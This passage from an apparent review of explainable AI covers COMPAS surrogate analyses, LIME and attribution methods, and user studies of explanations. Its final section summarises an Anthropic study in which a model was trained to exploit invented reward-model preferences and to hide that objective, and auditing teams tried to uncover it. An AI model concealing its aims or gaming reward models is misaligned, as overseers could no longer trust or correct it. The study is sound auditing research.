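The regression also had terms for other ethnic groups. The baseline is a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and did not reoffend. His chance of a medium or high score is 17.9 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent for a black man with the same record. ProPublica therefore stated that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score, but this percentage depends on the defendant. With five prior offences, the chances are 45 per cent for the white man and 57 per cent for the black man, a relative difference of 26 per cent. For the violent-crime score,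 the weight for black defendants was 0.659, which ProPublica reported as a 77 per cent greater likelihood of a higher score.

The regression is an unusual surrogate because it includes later reoffending, which COMPAS could not have used. ProPublica wanted to know whether black and white defendants with similar records and later conduct got similar scores, not to reconstruct the formula. Judged by these features, they did not, but the regression cannot show why. COMPAS has no question about race, so the difference must come from something correlated with race. That could be an answer missing from ProPublica's data, such as whether the defendant has a job, or a feature that the regression represents badly.

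ProPublica also compared how often the score was wrong for black and white defendants. That comparison belongs to a separate dispute about what makes a score fair, and it doesn't involve a surrogate.

### The shape of the age curve

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that ProPublica represented age badly. Its three age groups make no distinction between a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old.

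Suppose a secret score depends only on age and gives 8 points at 26 and 4 points at 40. Among the black defendants in the middle age group, 60 per cent are 26 and the rest are 40. Among the white defendants, the shares are reversed. The black defendants then average 6.4 points and the white defendants 5.6. A surrogate with only age group and race as inputs will give race a weight of 0.8 points, although the score does not use race. If the surrogate used exact ages, that weight would be zero. Black defendants in Broward County did tend to be younger than white ones, so a surrogate for COMPAS could have given weight to race for the same reason.

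To find the real age curve, Rudin and colleagues started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violent-crime score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest and three subscales for past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. They had none of the 12 answers on work and education, so fitting a formula to all defendants could have been misleading. Instead, they looked at the lowest score at each age. A person with no record before the current arrest and the least risky answers to everything else should have the lowest possible score for that age, leaving only the age terms in the sum.

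If the guide were exact, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line. They lie on a curve that the researchers approximated from 92 people:

| Age | Change in the violent-crime score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.8 | −0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.5 | −0.070 |
| 34.5 to 47.9 | −0.040 |
| Above 47.9 | −0.026 |

The method assumes that the terms add up, that only the age terms can lower a score, and that the data contain a minimum-risk person at most ages. The researchers could not check this for work and education. Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, take this as a sign that the company transforms age, which seems a fair reading.

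Next, they subtracted the age curve from each score and trained models to predict the remainder using criminal history and age at first arrest, with and without race as an input. The table shows the typical error (root mean square).

| Model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violent-crime score, without race | Violent-crime score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
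| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. However, adding race lowered the error by 2 to 3 per cent in all eight comparisons, and even a small reduction in error can correspond to a noticeable gap between groups. If half of the defendants were black and race were unrelated to the other features, the linear model's improvement on the general score would imply a gap of about 0.22 points. In the reconstructed curve for that score, being about seven years younger would raise a 40-year-old's score by the same amount.

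The reanalysis therefore weakens ProPublica's explanation without establishing the opposite one. Rudin and colleagues point out more generally that an accurate surrogate doesn't show whether COMPAS depends on race, because a surrogate that uses race and one that doesn't may be almost equally accurate. They mention a separate study that addresses this by searching all the models that approximate COMPAS well for those that rely on race most and least. They also acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

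In a 2018 preprint, Rudin and colleagues described ProPublica's age term as linear, which they corrected to three age groups in the published article. They also found in the article that the scores depended only weakly on criminal history. After Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges, the researchers switched to arrests, and the relationship looked somewhat clearer. Fitting a surrogate to the wrong version of an input can make that input look unimportant.

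### Global surrogates and extracted trees

Approximating a black box is much easier for an analyst who can run it. The analyst fits a global surrogate to the black box's own predictions, as with the car dealer's small tree, and should then compare the two models on inputs left out of the fitting.

The researchers who studied COMPAS had scores only for real defendants, so they could not choose the inputs. Even so, a very simple surrogate can capture much of the variation in scores. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* that age alone explains almost 60 per cent of the variation in the violent-crime score.

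In 1996, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik described Trepan, a program that extracts a decision tree from a neural network. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows. If each split halves 1,000 records, only about 16 remain in a branch after six splits, too few to choose the next split reliably. Trepan generates new inputs that belong in that branch, labels them by running the network, and uses them to choose the split. It always extends the branch that could most increase the tree's fidelity to the network, so a person can stop it at a readable size and keep the most useful splits.

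The measured fidelity depends on which inputs the analyst uses for the comparison. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes this choice part of the definition:

D = average of (g(X) − f(X))², with X drawn from μ

Here f is the black box's predicted probability, g is the surrogate's, and μ is the chosen distribution of inputs, which need not be the one used for fitting. A surrogate fitted to defendants in one county could have a low D there and a high D in a county with older defendants. Rare outcomes cause another problem. If a black box rates 95 per cent of people as low risk, a surrogate that always predicts "low" agrees with it 95 per cent of the time but never identifies anyone at high risk. To address this, Dembinsky and colleagues describe calculating fidelity separately for each class.

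Language models can now build such surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model examined models that predict either death alone or death or dependency, by running them on inputs it chose. An audit typically took 16 minutes. On test inputs, its surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log odds, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. A difference of 0.126 would turn a predicted risk of 10 per cent into about 11.2 per cent, which is close enough for many purposes, though errors may be larger for some patients.

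A high-fidelity surrogate can still miss what makes the black box more accurate than a simpler model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and compared both with linear models trained directly on the data. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost its advantage in accuracy, and several predicted outcomes less accurately than the directly trained linear models. If a network is only slightly more accurate than a linear model, the few per cent of variation that the surrogate misses can account for the whole advantage.

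### LIME

LIME gives up on imitating the whole model and imitates it only near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for explaining any classifier. It looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over altered versions z of the input x. The weight π(z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance d between x and z grows, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the complexity of g, for example with the number of features it uses.

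For a text, the program creates the altered versions by deleting random words. For a table, it usually draws random values from a range as wide as that of the training data, so many samples are far from x and the sample weights have to make the explanation local. The program then runs the black box on every sample, fits a weighted linear model and reports that model's coefficients.

The reconstructed COMPAS age curve shows how much the width matters. Suppose LIME explains the violent-crime score of a 21-year-old and samples the ages 19, 20, 21, 31 and 41.

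| Width σ | Reported effect of one more year of age |
|---|---|
| 2 years | −0.205 |
| 10 years | −0.092 |
| 20 years | −0.079 |

With a width of 2 years, the samples at 31 and 41 have almost no weight, and LIME finds the slope at the defendant's age. With 20 years, it finds a slope between those of the steep and flat parts of the curve. Both are correct, but they describe different age ranges, and a user who sees only the number can't tell which range it describes.

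The result also depends on which random samples LIME draws. If it draws a 23-year-old instead of the 41-year-old, the result for a width of 20 years changes from −0.079 to −0.095. Real runs use thousands of samples, which reduces this variation, but some remains when the neighbourhood is narrow, because only the few samples close to the input have much influence on the fit.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) measured the uncertainty in LIME's explanations by running LIME 100 times on each input. One test used artificial data in which different features mattered in different regions. The features LIME selected varied between runs and often were not the ones that mattered locally. In one region, it selected a feature that only determined which region an input belonged to. Sampling ten times closer to the input removed that feature and recovered much of the true local pattern. The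 experiments also found uncertainty in LIME's explanations of newsgroup posts and COMPAS data.

There is still no general rule for choosing the width. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a strongly curved model needs a narrow neighbourhood, but a person who wants an explanation usually doesn't know how curved the model is. Some researchers increase the number of samples until the results are stable, which deals with the randomness but still leaves the width to be chosen. Others replace the linear model with a more flexible one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) tests such models by comparing them with the black box at 50,000 artificial points within a fixed radius of the input, but that radius also has to be chosen.

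A perfect local fit is also weak evidence, on its own, about the rest of the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) compares what a user knows about a model before and after an explanation. If the model could be any function at all, common local explanations add nothing useful. They become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple, or that it is robust, meaning that small changes to the input don't change its output much. A slope of −0.205 at age 21 helps predict the score at 22 only if the score doesn't jump suddenly in between.

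### Attribution scores as local surrogates

LIME's output looks like a feature summary because it is a list of weights. The overlap extends beyond LIME, since *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves that eight popular attribution methods all fit a linear model to the black box around one input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether the linear model must match the black box's predictions or its gradients.

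| Method | How the input changes | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Random noise added to the features | Predictions |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the features | Gradients |
| Plain gradients | The same, with the noise shrinking to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by a common factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | The same, with the factor close to 1 | Gradients |
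| LIME | Random features set to zero, with small changes counting more | Predictions |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Predictions |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Predictions |

KernelSHAP computes Shapley values as the weights of a linear surrogate, as the values for loan applicant A show. The surrogate starts at the average score of 40 and adds +10 if the analyst knows A's job, −5 for savings and −15 for history. When the analyst knows only the job, the surrogate gives 50, while the true average is 55. Of the other five sets of one or two known features, it is also 5 points too low for three and exact for two. With three features, KernelSHAP gives all six sets equal weight. The Shapley values have the smallest total squared error of any three values that add up to −10, although the linear fit is still imperfect.

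The choice of neighbourhood explains some of the disagreement between methods. For the car-pricing formula, plain gradients give age a score of −1,200 euros, its weight in the formula. The version of LIME that sets features to zero gives the age of a five-year-old car a score of −6,000 euros, the weight multiplied by the age. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they explained a linear model of life expectancy, and they prefer methods that recover a linear model's actual weights. Their preference makes sense for someone who wants to know the effect of a change, but someone who wants to divide the predicted price among the features would prefer the −6,000.

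Han and colleagues also prove that no method is best everywhere. For any surrogate that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any model of its type could achieve overall. For instance, the line that fits the COMPAS age curve at 21 is 2.8 points too low by age 41. The choice of test also partly determines which method does best. In their experiments, LIME, KernelSHAP and similar methods did best on tests that set features to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best on tests that added noise.

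For these eight methods, feature summaries and surrogates differ mostly in presentation. Schwalbe and Finzel had already found it hard to separate surrogates that imitate a model fully from those that only yield attribution scores. The two types still differ in practice, because a user can run a new case through an extracted tree, but a list of scores rarely gives them enough information to do the same. The proof does not cover other feature summaries, including guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, a heat-map method for images.

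### Rudin's case for transparent models

Rudin draws the more radical conclusion from the COMPAS dispute that courts should not use secret models at all. She considers explaining a black box a poor substitute for replacing it with a model people can read. A surrogate that always matched the black box could replace it, and any other surrogate will get some people's scores wrong.

The argument depends on whether readable models predict well enough. A program called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced a model that predicts a new arrest for

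- men aged 19 or 20,
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences,
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

and no arrest for everyone else. Such short models predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, according to the studies that Rudin and colleagues cite. They don't recommend using this one. Their point is that anyone can see what it does and object, for example to its different treatment of young men and women.

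equivant disputed a similar result in 2018, when a study in *Science Advances* found that a model with two features was as accurate as COMPAS. equivant suspected that the researchers had developed and tested their model on the same data. It also argued that equal accuracy was evidence that COMPAS works. But that is compatible with Rudin's argument, which requires only that secrecy brings no gain in accuracy.

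Readable models also make mistakes easier to find. Rudin and colleagues list people with long records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who got the lowest possible score for violence. They suspect errors in the inputs but can't confirm them. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole, found an error on his COMPAS form but, according to Rudin and colleagues, couldn't get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the error had affected his score. A judge who doesn't know how many points age or past crimes contribute to a score will also find it hard to decide how far a drug treatment programme should lower it.

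Northpointe replied that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process, but that doesn't help the defendant. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as advice if reports warned them that the company keeps the weighting secret. Rudin and colleagues noted in 2020 that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

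The strongest reason to keep building surrogates is that outsiders can't replace a model they don't control. Courts were using COMPAS whether or not a better model existed, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 evaluation at a county jail, shows that it is still under study. Rudin's own age curve is a partial surrogate, and without it the mismatch with the practitioners' guide might have gone unnoticed. The two positions are compatible because a court choosing a model can insist on one it can read, while a journalist investigating an existing score has to approximate it.

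The same problem now arises with commercial language models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Researchers sometimes study an open model in place of a closed one, though it is a looser substitute than the replacement built specifically for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests when this works and finds that two models can give matching predictions that depend on different parts of the input. Even similar internal mechanisms don't guarantee matching attribution scores. The paper recommends checking a substitute on the kind of question being studied, so a study of attributions needs evidence that the two models' attributions agree.

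## Experiments that compared kinds of explanation on people

An explanation can match a model closely and still be useless to its reader. Researchers test usefulness on people, usually with one of four measures. Suppose a buyer sees a model's price estimate for a flat and an explanation of it. Researchers can measure liking by asking the buyer to rate how clear or helpful the explanation is. They can measure trust by asking how confident the buyer is in the model, or by checking how closely the buyer follows its estimates. They can test how well the buyer predicts the model by asking the buyer to guess its estimate for another flat. They can test decision quality by comparing the buyer's own estimate with the actual sale price.

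One of these measures can change without the others. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that people may trust a model more after seeing an explanation without understanding the model any better. It adds that earlier experiments with deliberately wrong explanations measured only how accurate the person and model were together, so the results could reflect a change in trust. People can also make better decisions by simply copying a good model, as the anaesthetists who tested Prescience may have done.

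### Visible weights and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), one of the largest studies, reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that explained 82 per cent of the variation in prices. Some saw the model's weights, such as 350,000 dollars per bathroom and 1,000 dollars per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model had either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was displayed.

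In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing their model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone, so following it more closely would have helped them.

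One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Although the model's weights showed this, people who saw them corrected the error less than people who didn't.

A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer affected how they judged the odd apartments. The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the unusual layout, so in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned half the participants that the layout was unusual. Visible weights again made it harder for people who got no warning to correct the model's mistakes, but had no significant effect on those who were warned.

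The third experiment also measured trust by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from 1.0 to 1.2 million dollars after seeing a prediction of 1.4 million has a weight of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

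These results are evidence against showing the weights to every user by default, but not against readable models in general. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice. Internals that distract people who use a model case by case may still help people who check it in advance.

### Predicting a model of film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared more kinds of output but tested far fewer people, 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars.

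Each student received one kind of explanation per test: LIME's weights, rules from a method called Anchor, the most similar prototype, a series of small changes leading to a counterfactual, or a combination of all four. An Anchor rule lists conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same prediction. The prototypes came from separate networks of similar accuracy, so the students did not all study the same model.

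In one test, students predicted the model's output for new cases, studied explanations of other cases, and then predicted the output for the new cases again. In another, they saw a case with the model's prediction and had to predict its output after some words or values changed, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong on half the original cases, so students could not succeed by giving the true answer.

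| Output | Film reviews | Income records | New cases | Changed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor rules | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The columns for reviews and incomes combine both tests, and the other two combine both data sets. Without explanations, students were right about 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on incomes. Only LIME on income records and prototypes on changed cases improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and chance alone would produce about one such result in the table's twenty comparisons. The margins of error were also around 8 to 13 points, so the ranking is uncertain.

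One film review shows how explanations could fail. Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive prediction, but the changed review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and didn't help students. LIME gave very small weights to the words that changed, which suggested that the prediction would stay positive. The prediction turned negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were right. Such failures may be more common with text than with tables, because each review has different words, while a weight for education in an income table is also relevant to the next person.

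Students gave LIME and the combination the highest ratings on both kinds of data, although the combination did not clearly improve results. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output correctly.

### Finding a fault the user does not suspect

People may also use explanations to decide whether a model is fit for use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to assess models that identify dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some of the models were flawed because they relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training pictures of one breed.

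Participants saw heat maps, concept scores, influential training pictures or only the predictions. A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on a property defined in advance, such as a striped pattern. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible irrelevant signals. Everyone then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

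| Output | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept scores rejected the flawed model. Without the warning, heat maps and concept scores made people more hesitant about the flawed model than about the sound one, but their median rating of the flawed model was 3, the middle of the scale. The training pictures made people equally hesitant about both models.

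A concept score can confirm a suspicion, but somebody must first think of the concept, so it can hardly uncover a problem nobody suspects. Heat maps can raise false alarms. In separate calculations on medical and dog pictures, Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps often highlighted an added tag even when the model ignored it. The later, independent experiment with watermarked pictures of cats and dogs found the same problem.

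*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses computation to compare explanations from sound and flawed models. It suggests a more optimistic result for unknown signals, that some explanations may be effective. The two results are compatible, since an explanation can contain evidence of a fault that people fail to notice.

### Counterfactuals as points and as ranges

More recent experiments have compared feature summaries with counterfactuals. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, randomly assigned 236 people to see a model's house-price predictions alone or with SHAP values, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The model was a random forest with ten features, trained on artificial records that resemble the Dutch housing market, and its R² on test data was 0.77.

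A point counterfactual described one changed house whose predicted price was 50,000 euros lower. An interval counterfactual gave a range for each feature, such as a living area of 90 to 100 square metres instead of 95.

The experiment had three stages:

1. In 20 trials, participants saw a house, the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. In another 20, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction.
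3. In the last 30, they chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate. Better accuracy improved their chance of winning a gift card.

In the first stage, people given intervals made errors 0.164 standard deviations smaller than people given no explanation. The reductions for point counterfactuals (0.123) and SHAP (0.097) were not statistically significant. In the second stage, no group was significantly better than another at estimating prices or predicting the model's output.

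In the third stage, people with intervals chose the model significantly more often than people without explanations. This difference disappeared in the half of the trials where the researchers hid three of the ten features. In those trials, every group relied on the model more than half the time. People usually made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment, so following the model was mostly sensible. But the experiment used only one model, so it cannot show whether intervals would also lead people to follow a bad one.

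Results with intervals differed significantly from results with no explanation, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the study doesn't establish Röber and colleagues' claim that intervals are superior to the other explanations. The researchers also count accurate price estimates as evidence of understanding, but none of the explanations helped in the second stage, which tested understanding more directly.

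### Comparable houses with traced adjustments

Valuers often start with the sale prices of similar houses and adjust them for differences. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, built an explanation that does the same. It changes a similar house's features one at a time until they match those of the house being valued, and uses the model to work out how much each change affects the price.

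In one example, a similar house sold for 600,000 dollars. Adjusting that price for a smaller living area subtracted 76,800 dollars, a better condition added 2,800, and a location slightly closer to the centre added 44,800, which gives about 571,000. The same method adjusted a second house from 710,000 to 662,300 dollars. The display weighted the two results by similarity to get 620,200. The model's direct prediction was 504,600, so the explanation gave a second estimate based on real sale prices. The explanation combines existing data points (the houses sold) with synthetic ones (the houses at each intermediate step).

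The main experiment had 330 participants, who estimated either house prices or software developers' salaries. Each saw between one and four similar cases, in one of four displays:

- the cases alone
- the cases with a linear formula fitted to them
- the cases with all adjustments made in one step by a local linear formula
- the cases with traced adjustments

Participants gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value, and error was measured from the middle of that range. Participants who saw traced adjustments made the smallest errors and gave the narrowest ranges. The other three displays did not differ detectably from one another. Errors were smaller with two similar cases than with one, but rose again between three and four.

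This is good evidence that participants made better decisions, but not that they understood the model better. In the researchers' calculations on house prices, the traced estimate was closer to the true price than the estimates from the other displays, so participants could have improved by copying it. Participants did not have to predict the model's output, and every group saw similar cases. Ratings of ease of use did not differ between the displays.

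In interviews, some people said they found the intermediate steps overwhelming, and one had stopped opening them after a few practice cases. Five property professionals generally liked seeing one feature change at a time, which matched how they work. One objected that the intermediate houses had no real market price and could add uncertainty.

### Written text beside a chart

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation charts, including SHAP plots, LIME weights, partial dependence curves and heat maps. Each person saw every chart both with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. The text described how to read the chart, what it showed in this case and how it could help.

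On five-point scales, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained most. In an earlier sample of 63 people, with texts by GPT-4o, the two ratings rose by similar amounts (0.43 and 0.30), so the effect does not depend on one language model.

Both questions measured people's impressions, and the experiment did not test whether they understood the model or made better decisions. Some of the trust may also have come from reassurance. The text for a heat map of a faulty circuit board added that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent in an earlier study, and this heat map was among the charts with the largest gains in both reported understanding and trust. People spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with text, and the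 difference was not significant. The text may have saved them time on the chart, or they may not have read the text closely.

A comparison with explanations that have no useful content would help to separate these possibilities. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) made this comparison in a different task. The average error was 2.87 without explanations, 3.05 with explanations that had no useful content and 2.52 with explanations that people could act on. Yet survey ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Because people can be about as satisfied with a useless explanation as with a useful one, the ratings that Truss and colleagues collected should be treated with caution.

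The reader's background also affects which explanation they prefer. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a small preliminary study, average clarity ratings rose from 1.55 for SHAP charts alone to 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with text adapted to the context. But people with medical expertise could already read the charts and preferred short outputs.

### Repeated findings and disagreements

Several experiments have found that people's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to how useful the explanations are. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. Participants got no AI help, a prediction alone, or a prediction with examples, feature scores, rules or a counterfactual. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations, yet counterfactuals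 improved their overall accuracy. When the model was right, people with counterfactuals followed it more and found the task less demanding.

The explanations people prefer sometimes also help them perform better. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared counterfactuals with causal explanations and plain descriptions. Counterfactuals helped people reason about the system's decisions slightly better than causal explanations did, and people found them more satisfying and trustworthy.

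Feature scores also often fail to improve people's decisions about tabular data. They produced no gain in accuracy in the loan experiment and no significant gain in the Dutch house-price experiment. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found the same in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw a model's risk score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed mainly in how they filled in missing features.

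None of the eight versions made the reviewers more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to accept a model's mistakes. They also found that common computed scores, such as how few features receive most of the credit, did not reliably predict how clear people found the explanations.

Heat maps can nevertheless help with some visual tasks. They improved experts' performance in factory inspection and medical imaging in experiments by Senoner and colleagues, the source of the result quoted in the circuit-board text. The task probably explains much of the difference. An inspector can look at the highlighted part of a board and see whether it is faulty, but a loan officer cannot check a feature score against anything on the page. Even for images, a large experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, cited by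 Adebayo and colleagues, found heat maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures.

The task may also explain why point counterfactuals helped with loans but had no significant effect on house prices. A counterfactual for a loan shows what would switch the decision between yes and no. House prices have no natural cutoff, so the researchers had to choose the 50,000-euro difference themselves. The type of feature could also matter, since Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that people understand changes in categories better than changes in numbers.

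The evidence on whether explanations help people predict a model's output is also mixed. LIME helped students predict a model's output on income records, but SHAP did not help people predict the Dutch house-price model, even though both used tabular data. The students had some technical training and only had to choose between two income brackets. The house-price participants worked online and had to estimate an exact amount, which is harder. In two experiments, seeing the weights of a two-feature model helped people predict its prices, but those weights were the complete model and applied to every apartment.

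Researchers also disagree about which explanations make people follow a wrong prediction. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), the same people predicted incomes with feature scores and with similar examples. According to Cau and Spano, when the model was right, examples made people more accurate than they were with no AI, while feature scores tended to increase reliance on the model when it was wrong. But in an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues, people followed a confident but wrong model more often with examples than with feature scores or rules. The model's stated confidence may explain part of the difference, since high confidence alone made people rely on the model more in the loan experiment.

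## Auditing a language model with a hidden objective

In the dog-breed experiment, people rejected a flawed model only when they had both a warning and a score for the right concept. Someone who audits a language model may know that something is wrong but have no list of concepts to check. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a game that reproduces this situation. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a known fault and gave it to four teams who did not know what the fault was. The teams had access to different kinds of information about the model, so the game also roughly compares explanation outputs.

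The fault concerned reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate answers. Developers use these predicted scores to train chatbots. If the scores contain systematic errors, a chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers.

The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which found that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then rewarded the model for acting on 47 of these preferences and trained it to conceal the reason. The model also began to act on the other five, and on new preferences that appeared only in news articles in its prompt. Copying the 47 rewarded behaviours would not produce this result, so the researchers concluded that the model had a general objective of doing whatever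 reward models supposedly favour.

### Four teams and their tools

To win, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to these preferences and list more than 90 per cent of them. Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which about 450 of 4.5 million text sequences were invented documents. The fourth team could only ask the model questions.

| Team | Training data | Learned features | Researcher-hours | Found the cause |
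|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | 31 | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | 10 | yes |
| 4 | no | no | over 70 | no |

On team 1, a single researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour and looked through the features, learned by sparse autoencoders, that the sentence activated. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose example texts were the invented documents.

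Team 2 started by chatting with the model and noting its odd habits. It found a learned feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and then examined similar features. Later the team put a list of the habits into a prompt, and the eighth most active feature in that prompt led to the documents.

Without looking inside the model, Team 3 used a questioning technique that elicits information a model normally withholds, and noticed repeated references to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found one of the documents by searching for an invented person's name that had turned up elsewhere in the data.

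The internals therefore helped auditors find existing data points, but nobody read the objective directly from the network. A learned feature is labelled using the texts that activate it, and here those texts revealed the objective. Marks and colleagues compare this to training-data attribution in two steps, first from a behaviour to a learned feature and then from the feature to the training texts.

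The time each team took is weak evidence of how useful each tool was. The two teams with the same tools took 1.5 and 31 hours, and the team without learned features fell between them. Anthropic had planned only one team with learned features. When one member found the documents before most of the others had started work, the organisers put that researcher and anyone who had seen the solution in team 1, and everyone else in team 2. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest individual. Team 4 differed from the others in several ways at once, since its researchers came from outside Anthropic and had neither the data nor the weights. But team 3 succeeded without using the weights, which suggests that the missing data mattered more.

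### Could a search engine have done the same?

After the game, Marks and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They used team 1's sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. One of the invented documents came 20th, so an auditor could have found it without using the audited model. The learned feature may therefore have only detected that the sentence and the documents were both about AI behaviour.

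The learned features did better on other queries. In one answer about wedding rings, the model added the atomic number of gold, another of the supposed preferences. A learned feature for reward-model preferences was the 18th most active of a million on this text. Semantic search usually failed on such examples, because an answer about rings has little in common with a document about reward models. This is better evidence that the internals contained something useful, since they connected a symptom with its cause even though the query didn't name the cause. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests.

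The training data also made the game easier than a real audit, because it explicitly described the objective. A real model might acquire an objective from many texts that never mention it.

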